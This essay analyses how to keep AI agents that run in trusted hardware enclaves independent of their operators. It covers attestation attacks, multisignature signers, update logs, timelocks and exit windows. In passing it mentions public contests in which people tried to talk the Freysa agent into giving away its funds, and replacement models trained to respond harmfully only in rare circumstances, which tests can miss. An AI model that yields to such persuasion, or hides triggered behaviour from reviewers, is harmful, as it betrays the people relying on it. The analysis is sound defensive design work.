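A smart contract's code runs on every node of a blockchain and contains no secrets, so it does not matter if one computer fails or someone takes it apart. An immutable agent, however, keeps a private key on particular machines, so it depends on those machines to keep running and protect the key. Developers often make contracts updatable by putting a permanent contract in front of a replaceable one and forwarding all calls to it, but this is of little help for an agent because it again raises the question of who can replace the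 code.

### When the machine fails

If only one processor can unseal an agent's keys, the agent loses access to its money and identity if that chip fails. The machine's owner can also cause this loss deliberately, because SGX derives its sealing keys partly from a stored value that the owner can change. Changing that value makes all previously sealed data unreadable.

*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) reports that no commercial enclave technology offers secure updates or migrations that preserve an enclave's state. According to the paper, the only method today is to take the code, state and keys out in plaintext and load them into a new enclave, which lets whoever does it keep a copy. Wilde and colleagues built Keyfort, an extension to the trusted firmware of enclaves on RISC-V, an open processor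 design. Keyfort moved up to 16 kilobytes of state to another device with 0.7 seconds of downtime. It can also pass state to a new software version, so it would need changes before an immutable agent could use it.

Their account of the alternatives is too pessimistic for programs that have their own transfer routine. Chen and Zhang describe a routine in which two enclaves verify each other's measurements, agree on an encryption key, and transfer secrets over the encrypted channel. The first enclave can delete its copy once the second confirms receipt. An immutable agent could use such a routine to keep backups on other machines while accepting only exact copies of itself. It would not need MAGE for this, since each copy only has to compare the other's measurement with its own.

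Backups protect the agent from hardware failure but make its secrets easier to steal. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that when several hosts run the same work, one honest host is enough to expose a wrong result, but each additional host is another place from which someone could steal secrets.

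### Firmware updates from the chip maker

Even if an agent's code never changes, the firmware beneath it does. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five rounds of security updates for SGX and TDX between February 2024 and February 2026. In each round, Intel publishes new reference data that verifiers compare with a machine's attestation. Verifiers can request the new data at once, but those who keep the default setting receive it 12 months later. Intel disclosed the latest round, which concerns only TDX, on 10 February 2026, so verifiers on the default setting will receive its data on 10 February 2027. A machine that still lacks the update will then fail a default check for current firmware, even though the agent's measurement has not changed.

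Intel controls the firmware, so even an immutable agent is not beyond all human control. The operator does not share that control, because it cannot sign Intel's firmware. The greater danger is that an operator who hosts the machine could skip a firmware update. Once the flaw fixed by the update is public, the operator may be able to use that flaw to read the agent's keys. A developer could program the agent to stop working on outdated firmware, but a careless host could then shut it down by failing to install updates, and it would stop permanently when Intel no longer supported the chip.

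An image can also outlast the services it depends on. Older SGX machines produced encrypted attestations that only an Intel service could verify. Intel shut that service down on 2 April 2025, after recommending that users switch to other methods. An immutable agent whose code supported only the old method could not have switched. It could still sign payments, but a new counterparty could not verify what program was signing them.

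### Attacks that no update can fix

In autumn 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that require physical access to a server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says the equipment costs about $1,000, and that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. Both attacks extract keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, so the attacker can make one program pass for another. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of the blockchain Secret Network and received the secret seed that its genuine nodes share.

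The same trick would also work on an immutable agent that makes backups. If the agent sends its keys to any machine that attests to the right measurement, an attacker can obtain them with a forged attestation, even though the agent's code works as intended.

Attacks have since become cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from parts costing $159. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and can do everything else in software. The researchers made a rogue TDX machine attest as a trusted one. In TDX's default mode, they could also read the memory of a protected machine while its attestation still looked normal.

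Some recent attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor can read and alter virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and can forge their attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the root secret behind the attestations of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

Intel and AMD say that these products are not guaranteed to prevent attacks on the memory hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) likewise lists the machine's host among the parties a user has to trust not to attack it physically. This is reasonable for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider, but it does not help the counterparty of an agent that runs in its operator's own office, because the host there is the operator, from whom the agent is supposed to be independent.

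Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces TEE.fail and a similar attack, Battering RAM, to memory encryption in current chips, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. Only new hardware can change this, and Sakurai thinks waiting for it is unrealistic. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* is more optimistic about the technology. It notes that SGX once protected memory against the replay of old data but lost this protection because it slowed programs down. Chip makers could therefore offer stronger protection if enough customers would pay for it. They may well do so, but new chips would not help an agent whose keys only an existing chip can unseal.

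### Checking who has the machine

For now, the main defence against physical attacks is to verify who looks after the hardware. In Sakurai's design, a hosting company signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. A verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the processor's identifier with the one in the certificate. This stops an attacker who has extracted keys from a machine at home, because forged attestations still carry that machine's identifier. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel and AMD hardware. Intel now ships a similar mechanism for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

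*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every enclave-based network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a node or began to do so.

A certificate of this kind is only as trustworthy as the company behind it. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the company's own machines. That may be acceptable for operator independence, since the hosting company and the operator can be different parties. But an operator who rents an entire physical server may control its hypervisor, and could then try attacks like *Mior* without entering the building. The hosting company should also revoke the certificate when it sells the machine, which warns new counterparties but does not protect keys already on the machine.

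An immutable agent's software can stay the same indefinitely, but outsiders have reason to trust the agent only while its hardware is sound and someone other than the operator is guarding it. Operators would do better to make promises that last months or a few years than promises that last forever.

### Moving to a new agent

An operator who has promised never to change an agent can still publish an improved version as a separate agent, which creates its own keys and has its own wallet address. The original keeps running with its old code and keys, and each counterparty decides whether to switch to the new agent.

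Suppose the escrow agent from the earlier example misreads one kind of test result. The operator cannot repair the agent but can launch a corrected version. New buyers inspect that version and deposit their money there. The 30 ether already in the old version remains there until the deal ends, unless that version has a function that releases the money when both buyer and seller sign. Developers who want people to be able to move to a new version have to include such a function in the first one, because they cannot add it later.

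Launching version 2 gives the operator no power over version 1. If version 2 is written to steal deposits, it can take only what people have chosen to put there, whereas a malicious update to a shared wallet could take everyone's money at once, even from people who never heard about the update. Migration also meets Chen and Zhang's demand for a new judgement of trust, since each person can decide whether to trust version 2 before moving. People who do nothing keep the program they originally accepted, along with its faults. Those faults may become more dangerous, because anyone can compare the two versions and see what the developer corrected.

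Releasing each new version as a separate agent works well when the agent mainly handles separate, short transactions, but badly when it has something valuable that cannot be transferred to its successor. For example, version 2 can take over version 1's X account and followers only if version 1 gives up the password, which its code should not allow. A reputation for honest settlements also stays with the old address. The operator could tell people that the new agent is the successor, but an announcement from the old agent would be more credible. If the operator can trigger that announcement, the operator can speak in the agent's name, which is a form of control.

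Funds can also get stuck. Another contract may name the old address as the only one allowed to collect a debt. A depositor may have died or lost the key needed to withdraw. Money that the agent earned for itself has no depositor to move it. In a marketplace, a buyer gains little by moving unless the sellers move too, so people may stay with the worse version.

Somebody has to keep the old agent running. If the operator pays for the server, it can stop paying, and then nobody can choose to stay with the old agent. Switching an agent off is different from steering it, but it may push everyone towards a program that the operator has written. The agent could hold a reserve of money and pay a hosting company directly, which would keep it running until the money ran out or the company withdrew the hardware. Volunteers could also run exact copies, but each volunteer would have physical access to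 a machine containing the keys.

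## Updates approved by the developer or a group of signers

An agent that keeps its wallet, accounts and reputation through an update needs someone to approve the new code. In the simplest arrangement, the developer approves each release by signing it with a private key.

### One developer key

As with SGX's signer rule, the agent's secrets then go to any build with the developer's valid signature. This protects the secrets from the company that hosts the machine and anyone who breaks into it, but not from the developer.

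If the developer of the escrow agent signs a version that steals the wallet key by sending it to a private server, the attestation and signature are still genuine, because they identify only the program and who approved it. For a counterparty whose software accepts any build signed by this developer, the check succeeds even as the key is being stolen. A counterparty who accepts only one exact measurement will see an unfamiliar hash at the next check, but the money may be gone by then.

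This design therefore fails the independence test for any promise, however short, because the operator can change the code alone, with no delay and no limits on what the new code may do. Anyone who steals the signing key gains the same power. *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025), a guide to controlling blockchain contracts by the security firm Trail of Bits, places a single key at level 1 on its scale.

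### Recording every update in a log

A developer can keep the power to update code while making secret updates much harder. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for doing this in services that divide a secret among several servers, such as a backup service that splits each user's key so that no single server can reconstruct it. Splitting the key gives little protection if one developer administers all the servers, because an attacker with the developer's credentials can collect every share. Separate organisations could run the servers, but that takes a lot of coordination. The system instead lets users audit what the developer does.

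Each server's enclave holds a small, permanent program called the framework, together with a public key for verifying updates. An update then works as follows:

1. The developer signs the new code and sends it to the framework, which verifies the signature.
2. Before running the code, the framework alerts the client and sends it the code's hash.
3. The framework adds the hash to a log that allows additions but no changes or deletions.
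4. The new code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it cannot reach the framework or the log.

The framework has to make the announcement because nobody can rely on a malicious new version to announce itself. The log is a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before:

entry i = hash(entry i−1, hash of version i)

Altering an old record would change every later entry, so a client who remembers the latest entry would notice. In a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, the enclave and sandbox increased the time needed to produce one share of a digital signature from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds.

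Under SGX's signer rule, an operator can run a hostile build for a minute and then restore the original unnoticed. The log makes this detectable because it keeps the hostile build's hash. The developer is supposed to publish the source of every version, so a hash with no matching source is a warning sign.

But a warning does not stop the update. If the escrow agent's operator signs a build on day 4 that takes the 30 ether, the framework accepts it because the signature is valid. The buyer receives an alert, perhaps seconds before the transfer, and afterwards has good evidence for a court. The design sets no waiting period between the alert and the new code running, and a short one would be little help to a buyer whose money is already in escrow.

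A malicious update may also look harmless. Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge that their design offers only limited protection against a malicious developer, who could insert a backdoor that is very hard to find even in published code. They suggest that developers of highly sensitive applications consider giving up the ability to update. The log still deters a company that would lose customers if it were caught, much as public logs of website certificates discourage the companies that issue them from cheating. It is a weaker deterrent to an anonymous operator planning a single theft.

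#### What several trust domains add

Dauterman and colleagues call each separately run server a trust domain. Every domain keeps its own copy of the log, and the client compares the copies. If at least one domain is honest, a false history in another will not match its copy. This helps against a host that tampers with stored data. Harnik and colleagues, in their work on harassment complaints, point out that SGX cannot prevent a host from restoring an older copy of an enclave's saved state. A single machine might therefore present an old log from before the hostile build, but an attacker would have to present the same old log on every domain to fool a careful client.

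Several domains also reduce dependence on one chip maker. Dauterman and colleagues recommend different kinds of enclave in different domains, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the whole service. They note that few companies make enclaves, so a service with many domains will have to use some products more than once.

None of this restrains the developer, because every framework accepts the same signature. One signed update can reach all the domains, and if each holds a share of a wallet key, the new code can gather the shares. To prevent that, someone other than the developer has to control which updates at least some of the domains accept.

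Some services divide control between organisations. Firefox's maker collects usage statistics through two servers, one of its own and one belonging to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt. Dauterman and colleagues report that ISRG had to debug and test across organisations with no common release process. Meta at first needed months to bring each new advertiser into a similar system. Dauterman and colleagues treat this coordination as an obstacle to remove. However, an agent that claims independence from its operator cannot avoid all of it, because the claim requires an outsider who can refuse an update.

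### How many keys the operator may hold

The usual way to involve others is a multisignature wallet that owns the approved-code list. Suppose the wallet has *n* keys, any *k* of them can approve a build, and the operator controls *m*. Then:

the operator can approve a build alone if m ≥ k

the outsiders can approve a build without the operator if n − m ≥ k

An operator who wants to make a credible promise must therefore hold fewer keys than an update requires, which means at most one key in a 2-of-4 wallet. The other three holders could then install a build against the operator's wishes. This is compatible with the agent's independence from its operator, but it leaves counterparties dependent on those three people.

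A 3-of-4 wallet in which the operator holds two keys avoids both problems, because the operator needs a signature from one outsider and the two outsiders need one from the operator. However, either side can block a repair. An operator might use that veto to protect a fault that benefits it, such as a bug that makes an agent overpay one of the operator's other companies.

These calculations hold only if the keys belong to different parties. Trail of Bits puts what it calls the centralised multisignature wallet at level 2 of its scale. A thief needs more than one key to such a wallet, but a single organisation still controls it. The wallet therefore protects the organisation against thieves and its own members, but gives no protection against the organisation itself.

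### An override written into the first version

The complaints system of Harnik and colleagues uses group approval without a blockchain contract. Its enclaves copy the encryption key among themselves so that it survives if a machine fails. Before a transfer, the two enclaves exchange public keys, attestations and leases, which are expiring permissions that administrators sign. Each enclave checks that the other has enough valid leases, that Intel's signature is genuine, and that the other's measurement equals its own. Special leases can relax only the last condition.

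The first version has to contain the override because that version holds the key and controls who gets it. Its developers must also write the upgrade criteria into its code, which helps the agent stay independent. If the approvers' public keys are part of the code, as the regular administrators' keys are, the operator needs an approved upgrade to replace an approver who refuses to sign.

If special leases follow the same format as ordinary ones, approval of an upgrade also applies to only one enclave and for a limited time. An ordinary lease identifies its enclave by a hash of the enclave's public key and expires after, for example, a day. By contrast, a build added to a dstack list stays eligible until the owner removes it.

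Harnik and colleagues promise secrecy against corrupt administrators, but they say in a footnote that this depends on upgrades requiring additional permissions. If the operator is the whole organisation, its managers cannot give independent consent, so the special leases would have to come from outside it, such as from a victims' charity or a court-appointed trustee.

### Freysa's epochs and committee

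Freysa is an AI agent from November 2024, best known for public contests in which people tried to talk it into giving away its prize money. It runs in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. According to onchainlu's early 2025 essay *Freysa*, the agent has exclusive control during fixed periods called epochs, and people can intervene only in the transitions between them.

An update has three phases in this account. First, the running enclave signals that the epoch is ending, and committee members propose changes in a public code repository. Next, at least *m* of the *n* members approve the changes. Finally, a new enclave starts with the updated code, and the old enclave verifies the new one's attestation and transfers the agent's memory with proofs that nobody has altered it. The new enclave creates fresh keys.

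The software package's instructions, *Unleash Your Sovereign Agent*, describe a feature called key-sync that instead transfers a running agent's secrets to a new enclave. The developer enters the address of the committee's multisignature wallet and its threshold in a configuration file. The old enclave acts as the leader and the new one as the follower. Someone gives the follower the leader's network address, then builds and starts the new image. The follower's log shows whether the transfer succeeded.

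With fresh keys, the agent gets a new wallet address, and the old enclave has to send the agent's money there before shutting down. Key-sync keeps the same wallet, but an old enclave that keeps running can still sign for it. The two methods give the agent similar independence from its operator, since either way the agent's property ends up with code that the committee approved.

The epochs matter much more. If the enclave's code blocks any transfer before a fixed date, even a committee made up entirely of the operator's friends cannot replace the agent before then, so the operator could promise independence until that date. However, the package instructions contain no such date or epoch length. A counterparty would need to find the restriction in the code of the agent they are dealing with, because without it the promise depends on the committee.

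onchainlu writes that the committee ensures that no single entity can force changes, but describes its members only as *m* of *n*. The instructions leave the choice of wallet to the developer. A developer who enters the address of a wallet with three keys, and keeps all three, has a committee in form only. The example settings point to a test network, so they do not reveal who approves updates for Freysa itself.

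### Separate votes on security and release

Sitouah and Bruschi (2026), in *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets*, propose a more elaborate design for the European Digital Identity Wallet, which lets people in the EU store official credentials on their phones. Their design would verify the credentials inside enclaves, so that cloud companies cannot read them. They point out that users would still have to trust the few organisations that maintain the enclave's code, and that a malicious update from one of these organisations could affect everyone.

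They therefore divide approval between two groups. Developers submit the hash of a new version, with its build files, to a governance contract. The first group, security auditors, review the source, reproduce the build and sign the hash if they are satisfied. Once enough have signed, the contract passes the version to the second group, application approvers, who judge whether it meets operational needs. If enough of them also sign, the version becomes the current release, and a second contract authorises the key service to give it keys.

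If *a* auditors and *b* approvers must sign, the operator can approve a build alone only if it controls at least *a* auditor keys and *b* approver keys. An operator that appoints every approver still cannot act alone if enough auditors are independent. This is easier to arrange than independence in both groups, and it lets the operator keep control of commercial decisions about releases. The protection disappears if the same people are in both groups.

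Sitouah and Bruschi ask the auditors to judge security, integrity and confidentiality. A build of the escrow agent that leaks the wallet key should fail such an audit, but one that resolves ambiguous test results in the seller's favour might pass because it contains no security flaw. The application approvers might also regard it as an ordinary product decision. If the operator has promised not to influence who gets paid, somebody has to check each build specifically for such influence.

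The design also splits the master key among the key service's nodes, each of which checks the approved version before releasing its share. This makes the key harder to steal from the service. But the approved application collects the shares and reconstructs the master key in its own enclave, so a hostile build that passes both votes gets the whole key.

People can also hold shares of a master key in case all the machines fail. *TEE service governance and provisioning framework*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, offers this as an option and warns that administrators could combine their shares privately and possibly reach the application's secrets. Doing so would require no new build and leave no record on the blockchain. If the people who approve code also hold recovery shares, a counterparty has to trust them both to reject bad builds and never to combine their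 shares secretly.

Sitouah and Bruschi imagine a consortium of developers, auditors, government assessment bodies and community representatives running the blockchain behind the system. Someone still has to register the first auditors and approvers, and the protection against control by any one organisation depends on that choice.

### Who approves code at Lit Protocol

Lit Protocol offers a service that runs customers' code and signs with their keys. Its earlier network coordinated signatures from multiple nodes. The current version, Chipotle, runs in a dstack enclave on Phala's hosting platform, so it matters a great deal who may change the enclave's code. Lit documents this in unusual detail.

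As of mid-November 2026, according to Lit Protocol, Lit's 2-of-4 wallet approves code without a timelock, and Phala's 2-of-3 wallet owns the contract for operating-system images and the key service. Lit Protocol lists four checks that the enclave must pass at each start before it receives keys:

| What the key service checks | Who can change the accepted values |
|---|---|
| Operating-system image | Two of three Phala signers |
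| Measurement of the key service | Two of three Phala signers |
| Compose hash, which identifies Lit's code and settings | Two of four Lit signers |
| Identity of the device | Two of four Lit signers |

In June 2026 Lit Protocol stated that its own wallet also owned Phala's contract, and the claim was still in its *Full Verification Guide* in July. The November version corrects this and gives a command for reading the owner directly from the blockchain. Lit advises readers to confirm all such values themselves.

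A release begins when Lit's developers merge a reviewed change into a public code repository. GitHub, the company that hosts the repository, builds the image on its servers, and a public log records a signature showing where the image came from. An automated step then proposes the new compose hash to the wallet. Before approving it, each signer is supposed to:

- confirm that the image came from a reviewed change in Lit's repository,
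- recompute the compose hash and compare it with the proposed one,
- review the differences from the version now running.

After two approvals, someone executes the transaction, and Lit deploys the image. Anyone can later look up the transaction on the blockchain and see which signers approved it.

This careful procedure protects customers from a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but the contract enforces only part of it. The contract requires two valid signatures and cannot check whether the signers read what they approved. Two Lit signers who agreed to approve a hostile build could skip every item on the list.

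Lit Protocol's *quick verify* describes the code as gated by smart contracts and not by Lit, but the same guide says that any deployment requires "multiple Lit signers". In June, the documentation listed all four keys as Lit-controlled. Lit's own automated systems carry out the separate deployment step, so that step does not involve a second party. Lit's claim that "no single party at all" can push code alone is therefore true of any one person at Lit but not of the company.

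Phala does not provide the outside approval that Lit's updates lack. Its signers have no vote on an ordinary Lit release, because such a release changes neither the operating system nor the key service. Phala could perhaps stop hosting Lit's machine, but this would interrupt the service without giving Phala a say over the code.

The hosted service therefore fails the independence test when the operator is Lit. Lit could change this by giving outsiders three of the four keys, or by raising the threshold to three and giving them two.

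The answer is different when a customer runs an agent on Lit's service, because the customer is then the operator and all four Lit signers are outsiders. The customer cannot rewrite the enclave's code to extract a key, though it may have other ways to control the agent, such as its account settings. This protects people who deal with the agent from the customer tampering with the service's code, but it does not protect them from Lit.

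Lit also lets customers host the software themselves, with their own approved-code list and signers. They can then review each release for as long as they like and reject it. This makes a customer less dependent on Lit, but if the customer operates an agent, it also moves control of the code from an outsider to the operator. That is worse for the agent's counterparties unless the customer appoints outside signers.

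### When a signer is outside the operator

A signer counts as an outsider only if the operator cannot get the signature by ordering it, paying for it or replacing a signer who refuses. One can test this by imagining that the operator wants a harmful build, the signer objects, and the operator does everything it can to get the signature.

An employee who acts as a signer is in a weak position to refuse the operator. The operator can give instructions, threaten dismissal, and perhaps demand the key back as company property. Some employees would refuse anyway, and a company with many employees as signers is safer from a single dishonest director. But a counterparty who relies on employees refusing is trusting the character of people they have probably never met. Founders, major investors and staff of sister companies count as part of the operator for the same reason, even without an employment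 contract.

Reviewing code is skilled work, and unpaid signers may stop reading what they sign, but paying them can give the operator leverage. That leverage is small if the fee is fixed and paid in advance for a set term, whether or not the signer approves anything. A fee for each approved release rewards approval. A large client can also influence an auditing firm by hinting at future work, and a signer who holds many of the project's tokens may favour whatever raises the token's price.

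Operators often gain influence over signers by appointing them, but signers can be elected instead. In Shutter DAO's *Elect Emergency Multisig Committee for Octant v2 Pilot*, members voted on which five people would sign for an emergency wallet that requires three signatures. The signers can return invested money to the organisation's vault and pause further investment, but they need a full vote to move the principal elsewhere. An election makes signers independent of the operator only if the operator does not control the votes.

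Another approach is to draw signers from groups with different interests. Lido, a service for investing ether, uses such a committee to break deadlocks between its governing body and its protocol. *Lido Dual Governance Tiebreaker Committee* describes three groups, made up of participants in the wider Ethereum community, software builders and companies that run network nodes. Two of the three groups have to agree, so someone who captured one entire group would still need another. The first group needs three of its five members to agree. The proposed signers include people or teams from Sigma Prime, Nethermind and Blockworks, listed with their blockchain addresses.

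Appointing signers independently does little to protect the agent's independence if the operator can later remove them. If the company that owns the approved-code list can transfer it to a different wallet, a signer can block an update only until the transfer. The group that can change the signers therefore also belongs in *S*, and any waiting period before it can do so counts towards the delay. Harnik and colleagues fix the administrators' public keys in the code, which strictly limits such changes but also makes it hard to replace a signer who dies or loses a key. A wallet could instead require the remaining outsiders to choose the replacement.

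A signer also has to be able to judge the build. Lit's documentation points out that a compose hash is just 32 bytes and that approving it blindly would defeat the purpose. The signer needs the source code, a way to confirm that it produces the proposed image, enough time, and enough skill to notice a backdoor. Automation can help confirm that the image matches the source. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a build machine that runs in an enclave and verifies the maintainers' signatures before building. This ties the finished image to code that the maintainers signed, but someone independent of the maintainers still has to read the code. A replacement language model is harder to judge, because nobody can read its billions of numerical weights the way they would read a program. The signer would have to test how the new model behaves, and tests can miss a response that the developer trained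 it to give only in rare circumstances.

All of this assumes that different people hold the keys. *Improved Multisig Process and Transparency*, a post on Lido's forum, notes that a published list of signers does not prove that each is a different person. Even separate signers may store their keys carelessly. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* records a loss of $36 million at Humanity Protocol in June 2026. The project had two wallets, one requiring three of six signatures and the other three of five, and all the keys were on one laptop. The attacker used them to approve a malicious upgrade, which would have looked on the blockchain like agreement among several signers.

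## Updates that take effect only after a delay

A group of signers protects an agent only as long as its members guard their keys and read what they approve. A timelock adds a protection that does not depend on the signers. It is a contract that enforces a public waiting period between approving a change and applying it. The signers can still make changes, but everyone else can see a change coming and take their money out or finish their business before it takes effect.

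### How a timelock works

The timelock owns the contract it protects, such as an agent's approved-code list, so any change that needs the owner's permission has to go through the timelock. The signers schedule the change, and the timelock records which function it will call, the values it will pass, and the earliest time the call can run. Any attempt to run it sooner fails, no matter how many signers approve it.

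Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends putting a multisignature wallet in front of a timelock for dstack applications in production. A new version of an agent then goes through these steps:

1. The developer submits the new version's measurement to the wallet for approval.
2. Once enough signers have approved it, the transaction enters the timelock's queue.
3. The waiting period runs, and the agent carries on with its old code.
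4. Anyone can now execute the transaction, which makes the new version eligible for the agent's keys.

Phala suggests a timelock of 24 to 72 hours and five to seven signers from at least two organisations, two thirds of whom must approve. An operator that held four keys of a 4-of-6 wallet would meet these recommendations but could approve updates alone, so only the delay would restrain it. The timelock is optional, and many projects do not use one. Lit Protocol has none, and NEAR's *Security Considerations* recommends a multisignature wallet as the owner of an agent's contract but does not mention a delay.

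The signers cannot quickly remove a timelock that owns the list, because transferring ownership also requires the owner's permission, so it has the same delay as any other change.

The operator can return to an old version without waiting if it is still on the approved list, and Phala's *Upgrade Procedures* treats removing old versions from the list as an optional last step. If the old version has a security hole that the operator can exploit, the delay on new builds gives no protection. Removing a version's measurement also takes the full waiting period, even in an emergency. Phala chose this rule so that every change is open to review, but it lets code known to be compromised obtain the agent's keys for up to three days.

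A contract can avoid this by setting different delays for different actions. Gains Network's *Upgrades, updates, and timelocks* describes a trading platform where changes that could affect users' funds take effect after 14 days. Other changes take effect after three days, or immediately if they are urgent. An agent's contract could similarly allow immediate removals from the approved list, because a removal can stop the agent at its next restart but cannot install new code.

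An operator could also schedule a build, let the 72 hours pass, and execute the transaction weeks later, in the middle of somebody's deal. Phala suggests that transactions expire after 7 to 14 days, which would limit this. A counterparty should still read the queue before starting a deal and treat any change that has finished waiting as if it were already in effect.

### What people need to see during the wait

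For a dstack application, the queue shows only a function name and a hash. Phala warns signers that the usual tool for preparing the transaction does not check whether the hash corresponds to anything meaningful. For the wait to be useful, outsiders need the same material as a careful signer, so the developer has to publish the source code, the build instructions and a list of changes from the running version when the wait starts.

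The organisation L2BEAT rates how far users of Ethereum-based networks have to trust the people who run them. Its *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* similarly asks networks to publish the source code of the programs that secure users' funds, along with valid instructions for regenerating the values stored on the blockchain. It names Lighter as a network that would fail, because nobody could reproduce one of its contracts without the unpublished source code.

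The list of differences probably saves the most time, because someone who has read the old version can concentrate on what changed. Even a short change can hide a backdoor, however. *Evidence bundle*, a public report page for an application hosted in an enclave, automatically verifies that the running code matches a public repository, but leaves judging the code to a human reviewer. Counterparties who cannot read code can share the cost of one reviewer, and the waiting period gives that person time to review the code.

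The timelock cannot verify that the source code behind a scheduled hash has been published. A developer who schedules a hash on day 0 of a 30-day delay and releases the source on day 25 complies with the contract but leaves only five days for review. Counterparties therefore have good reason to treat a hash without published source as hostile and start leaving.

They also have to find out that a change is pending. Phala can automatically alert the team that runs the application when a developer prepares an update, but outsiders have to watch the contract themselves or use a service that does.

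### Working out the exit window

L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* defines the exit window as the time users have to leave before an unwanted upgrade, after subtracting the delays involved in leaving. People also need time to notice the change and understand it. If *D* is the delay, *r* the time to notice and review, and *w* the time a withdrawal takes, then:

exit window = D − r − w

Suppose an agent's code updates take effect after 30 days, a depositor needs 5 days to notice and review a change, and a withdrawal takes 7 days. The exit window is 30 − 5 − 7 = 18 days. The depositor can start withdrawing any time from day 5 to day 23 and have the money by day 30. L2BEAT's definition would give 23 days because it doesn't subtract the time for notice and review, but a depositor can't use those 5 days to react to a change they haven't yet seen or understood. If the result is negative, the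 new code takes effect before the depositor can finish withdrawing.

| Situation | *D* | *r* | *w* | Exit window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 days | 5 days | 7 days | 18 days |
| Withdrawals take 5 days | 30 days | 5 days | 5 days | 20 days |
| Somebody can pause withdrawals for 14 days | 30 days | 5 days | 21 days | 4 days |
| 72-hour delay | 3 days | 5 days | 7 days | −9 days |
| 72-hour delay, with fast alerts and instant withdrawal | 3 days | 1 day | 0 days | 2 days |

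The withdrawal times are realistic for some networks. According to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*, standard withdrawals from Base, an Ethereum-based network, now take five days instead of seven, and a faster route takes one. The pause matters because an operator that can suspend withdrawals could do so on the day it schedules a hostile update. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* therefore advises that an upgrade delay allow for any such pause. As the last two rows show, the longest delay Phala suggests can be adequate if the agent pays out on request, but useless if it does not.

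Users must also be able to leave without the operator's help. L2BEAT credits a network with an exit window only if users can get their transactions included and their withdrawals confirmed even when the operators refuse to cooperate. Many agents would fail this condition. If depositors can withdraw only by asking the agent to sign a payment, an operator who hosts the machine can schedule a hostile build, unplug the machine so that nobody can withdraw during the wait, and then restart it with the new build and take the agent's money. A safer design keeps deposits in a contract that lets people withdraw directly once the agent has been silent for a few days.

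A badly chosen timelock can create the same problem. *TEE-Hardened Autonomous Agent Wallet with Simplicity Pre-Execution* proposes a bitcoin wallet for agents in which, as a backup in case the enclave fails, a timelock gives human administrators control after 144 blocks, or about 24 hours. An operator who is also the administrator may be able to take the money just by switching the agent off for a day.

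### Deals that nobody can leave early

An exit window does not help the buyer in the escrow example, because the buyer cannot withdraw alone. The buyer needs the deal to end before new code can run.

If the delay is 30 days and the queue is empty on day 0, a 10-day escrow is therefore safe. In a 60-day escrow, the operator could schedule a hostile build on day 1 and control the agent from day 31, with 29 days left and the money still in escrow. The buyer and seller would have known about the build for a month, but they could do nothing unless they agreed on a refund and the agent's code allowed one.

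They could instead divide the work into two 30-day stages with separate deposits. Before paying for the second stage, the buyer checks the queue again. If a change is due on day 45, the second stage has to finish by then or move to another agent. This protects both deposits, but a seller who planned for 60 days of work may lose the second half. A 60-day delay would avoid this problem but leave known bugs unfixed for longer.

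### L2BEAT's thresholds and emergency councils

Most networks that L2BEAT rates are rollups. They process transactions outside Ethereum and post the results there, while a contract on Ethereum holds users' deposits. Anyone who can replace that contract may be able to take the deposits, so updates pose the same problem for rollups as for an agent that holds other people's money.

L2BEAT rates an exit window green if users have at least 30 days to leave, yellow if regular upgrades give them at least 7 but fewer than 30, and red below that. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* uses the same thresholds in sorting rollups by how much control their operators have given up. At Stage 0, a few parties control the network. Stage 1 requires an exit window of at least 7 days for regular upgrades, and Stage 2 requires 30, even for upgrades that token holders have voted for. Phala's suggested 24 to 72 hours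 would be red on L2BEAT's scale for any agent.

Stage 1 networks may also have a security council, a group that can upgrade the contracts immediately in an emergency. L2BEAT requires the council to have at least eight members from different backgrounds, with public names or pseudonyms, and at least 75% of them must approve an upgrade. Keys that belong to the same organisation count as one. In a council of eight, *D* is therefore zero for any six members acting together, even if everyone else must wait, and an operator who controlled six members could ignore the timelock. L2BEAT marks the exit window with a warning when a council has this power.

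At Stage 2, the council may act at once only on bugs that the blockchain itself can detect. In L2BEAT's example, the contract receives two valid proofs that contradict each other. At least one must be wrong, so the contract can detect that the proof system is broken without relying on anyone's judgment. The rollup Polygon zkEVM goes into an emergency mode when this happens.

An agent could have a similar exception, but it would cover few of the agent's possible faults, because a contract can detect that an agent paid an invoice twice but not that it misjudged an essay. Proof of a bug also does not determine what the replacement code should do, so an operator that controlled the council and knew of a detectable bug could trigger it on purpose and then install any code it liked.

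Some systems rely on somebody to veto a bad change during the wait, which is weaker than it looks. L2BEAT's *Stages update* examines an arrangement on the rollup OP Mainnet. The foundation behind the network could switch off the public proof system and post results itself, and 10 of the 13 council members could overturn a false result within seven days. To steal the deposits, the foundation needed only to bribe enough members to do nothing. If a veto takes *k* of *n* members, then:

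members who must stay silent = n − k + 1

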